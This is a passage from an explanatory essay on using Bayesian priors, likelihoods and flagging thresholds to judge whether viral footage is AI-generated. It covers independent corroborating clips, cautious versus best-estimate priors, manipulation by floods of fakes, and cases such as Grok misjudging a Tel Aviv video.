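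Independent footage can be even more useful. A video of the same wave hitting the same ship, filmed from another angle by an unrelated witness, might be 100 times as likely to exist if the first clip is authentic as if it is fake. Finding one would lower the chance that the ship clip is fake from 70% to about 2% at the new prior, and from 10% to 0.1% at the old one, so the platform should pass the clip under either prior.

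The second clip has to show the same scene, because confirming the event does not confirm the footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, citing accurate reports about the conflict from CNN and other outlets. Maduro's capture was real, but widely shared photographs of it were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark tool to trace some of them to Google's AI. A chatbot that reasoned only from the news could have wrongly denied the capture or wrongly accepted the photographs.

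The sources also have to be independent. Someone can generate several angles of the same invented scene and post them from different accounts, so a newsroom should contact the people who filmed the clips instead of just counting them.

People seldom check outside sources. On r/RealOrAI, only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited one, such as a reverse image search, while about 70% pointed to something visible or audible in the item. The forum's rules discourage people from posting the answer to a challenge, so the figure probably understates how often they would check sources in other settings. Commenters who cited an outside source concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all commenters who gave reasons.

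### Whether to use a deliberately cautious prior

Because false accusations can do so much harm, an operator might set the prior below its best estimate of prevalence. In the Minab case, for example, bereaved families should not have to prove that their children's graves are real, and a lower prior would make that demand less common. An operator who relies on published figures for disputed posts may also start with too high a prior.

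An up-to-date prior can also be manipulated. Someone who wants the public to dismiss real footage of an attack could flood a platform with fake clips of it. A judge that updated on those clips would then become more suspicious of the real footage too.

The main objection to a cautious prior is that it counts the harm of a false flag twice. By setting the threshold at 80%, the operator already treats a false flag as four times as bad as a missed fake. If 30% of clips are fake but the operator uses a prior of 10%, the software will flag only clips whose true probability of being fake is above 94%. The operator is then treating a false flag as about 15 times as bad, without having decided to.

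A low prior chosen to protect authentic posts on a platform also distorts the probability for everyone else who uses it. A newsroom that holds back any footage with more than a 20% probability of being fake would broadcast more fakes if it used that prior. Full Fact has also recorded chatbots accepting fakes as real, so suspicion of real footage is not the only danger.

Uncertainty about prevalence does not by itself justify a lower prior. If 10% and 30% are equally plausible, the prior that minimises expected loss is their average, 20%, because the loss at any given threshold changes linearly with prevalence. An operator who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome could choose a different prior, but should say so.

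It is better to keep the prior at the best estimate and express caution through the threshold, where others can see and dispute it. To address the separate risk of manipulation, a platform could use different priors for new accounts and for accounts with a record of authentic footage, so that a flood of fakes from new accounts would not count against an established photographer. First-time witnesses would still be at a disadvantage, so when a new account posts a clip of a major attack, a human should review it before the platform labels it fake.
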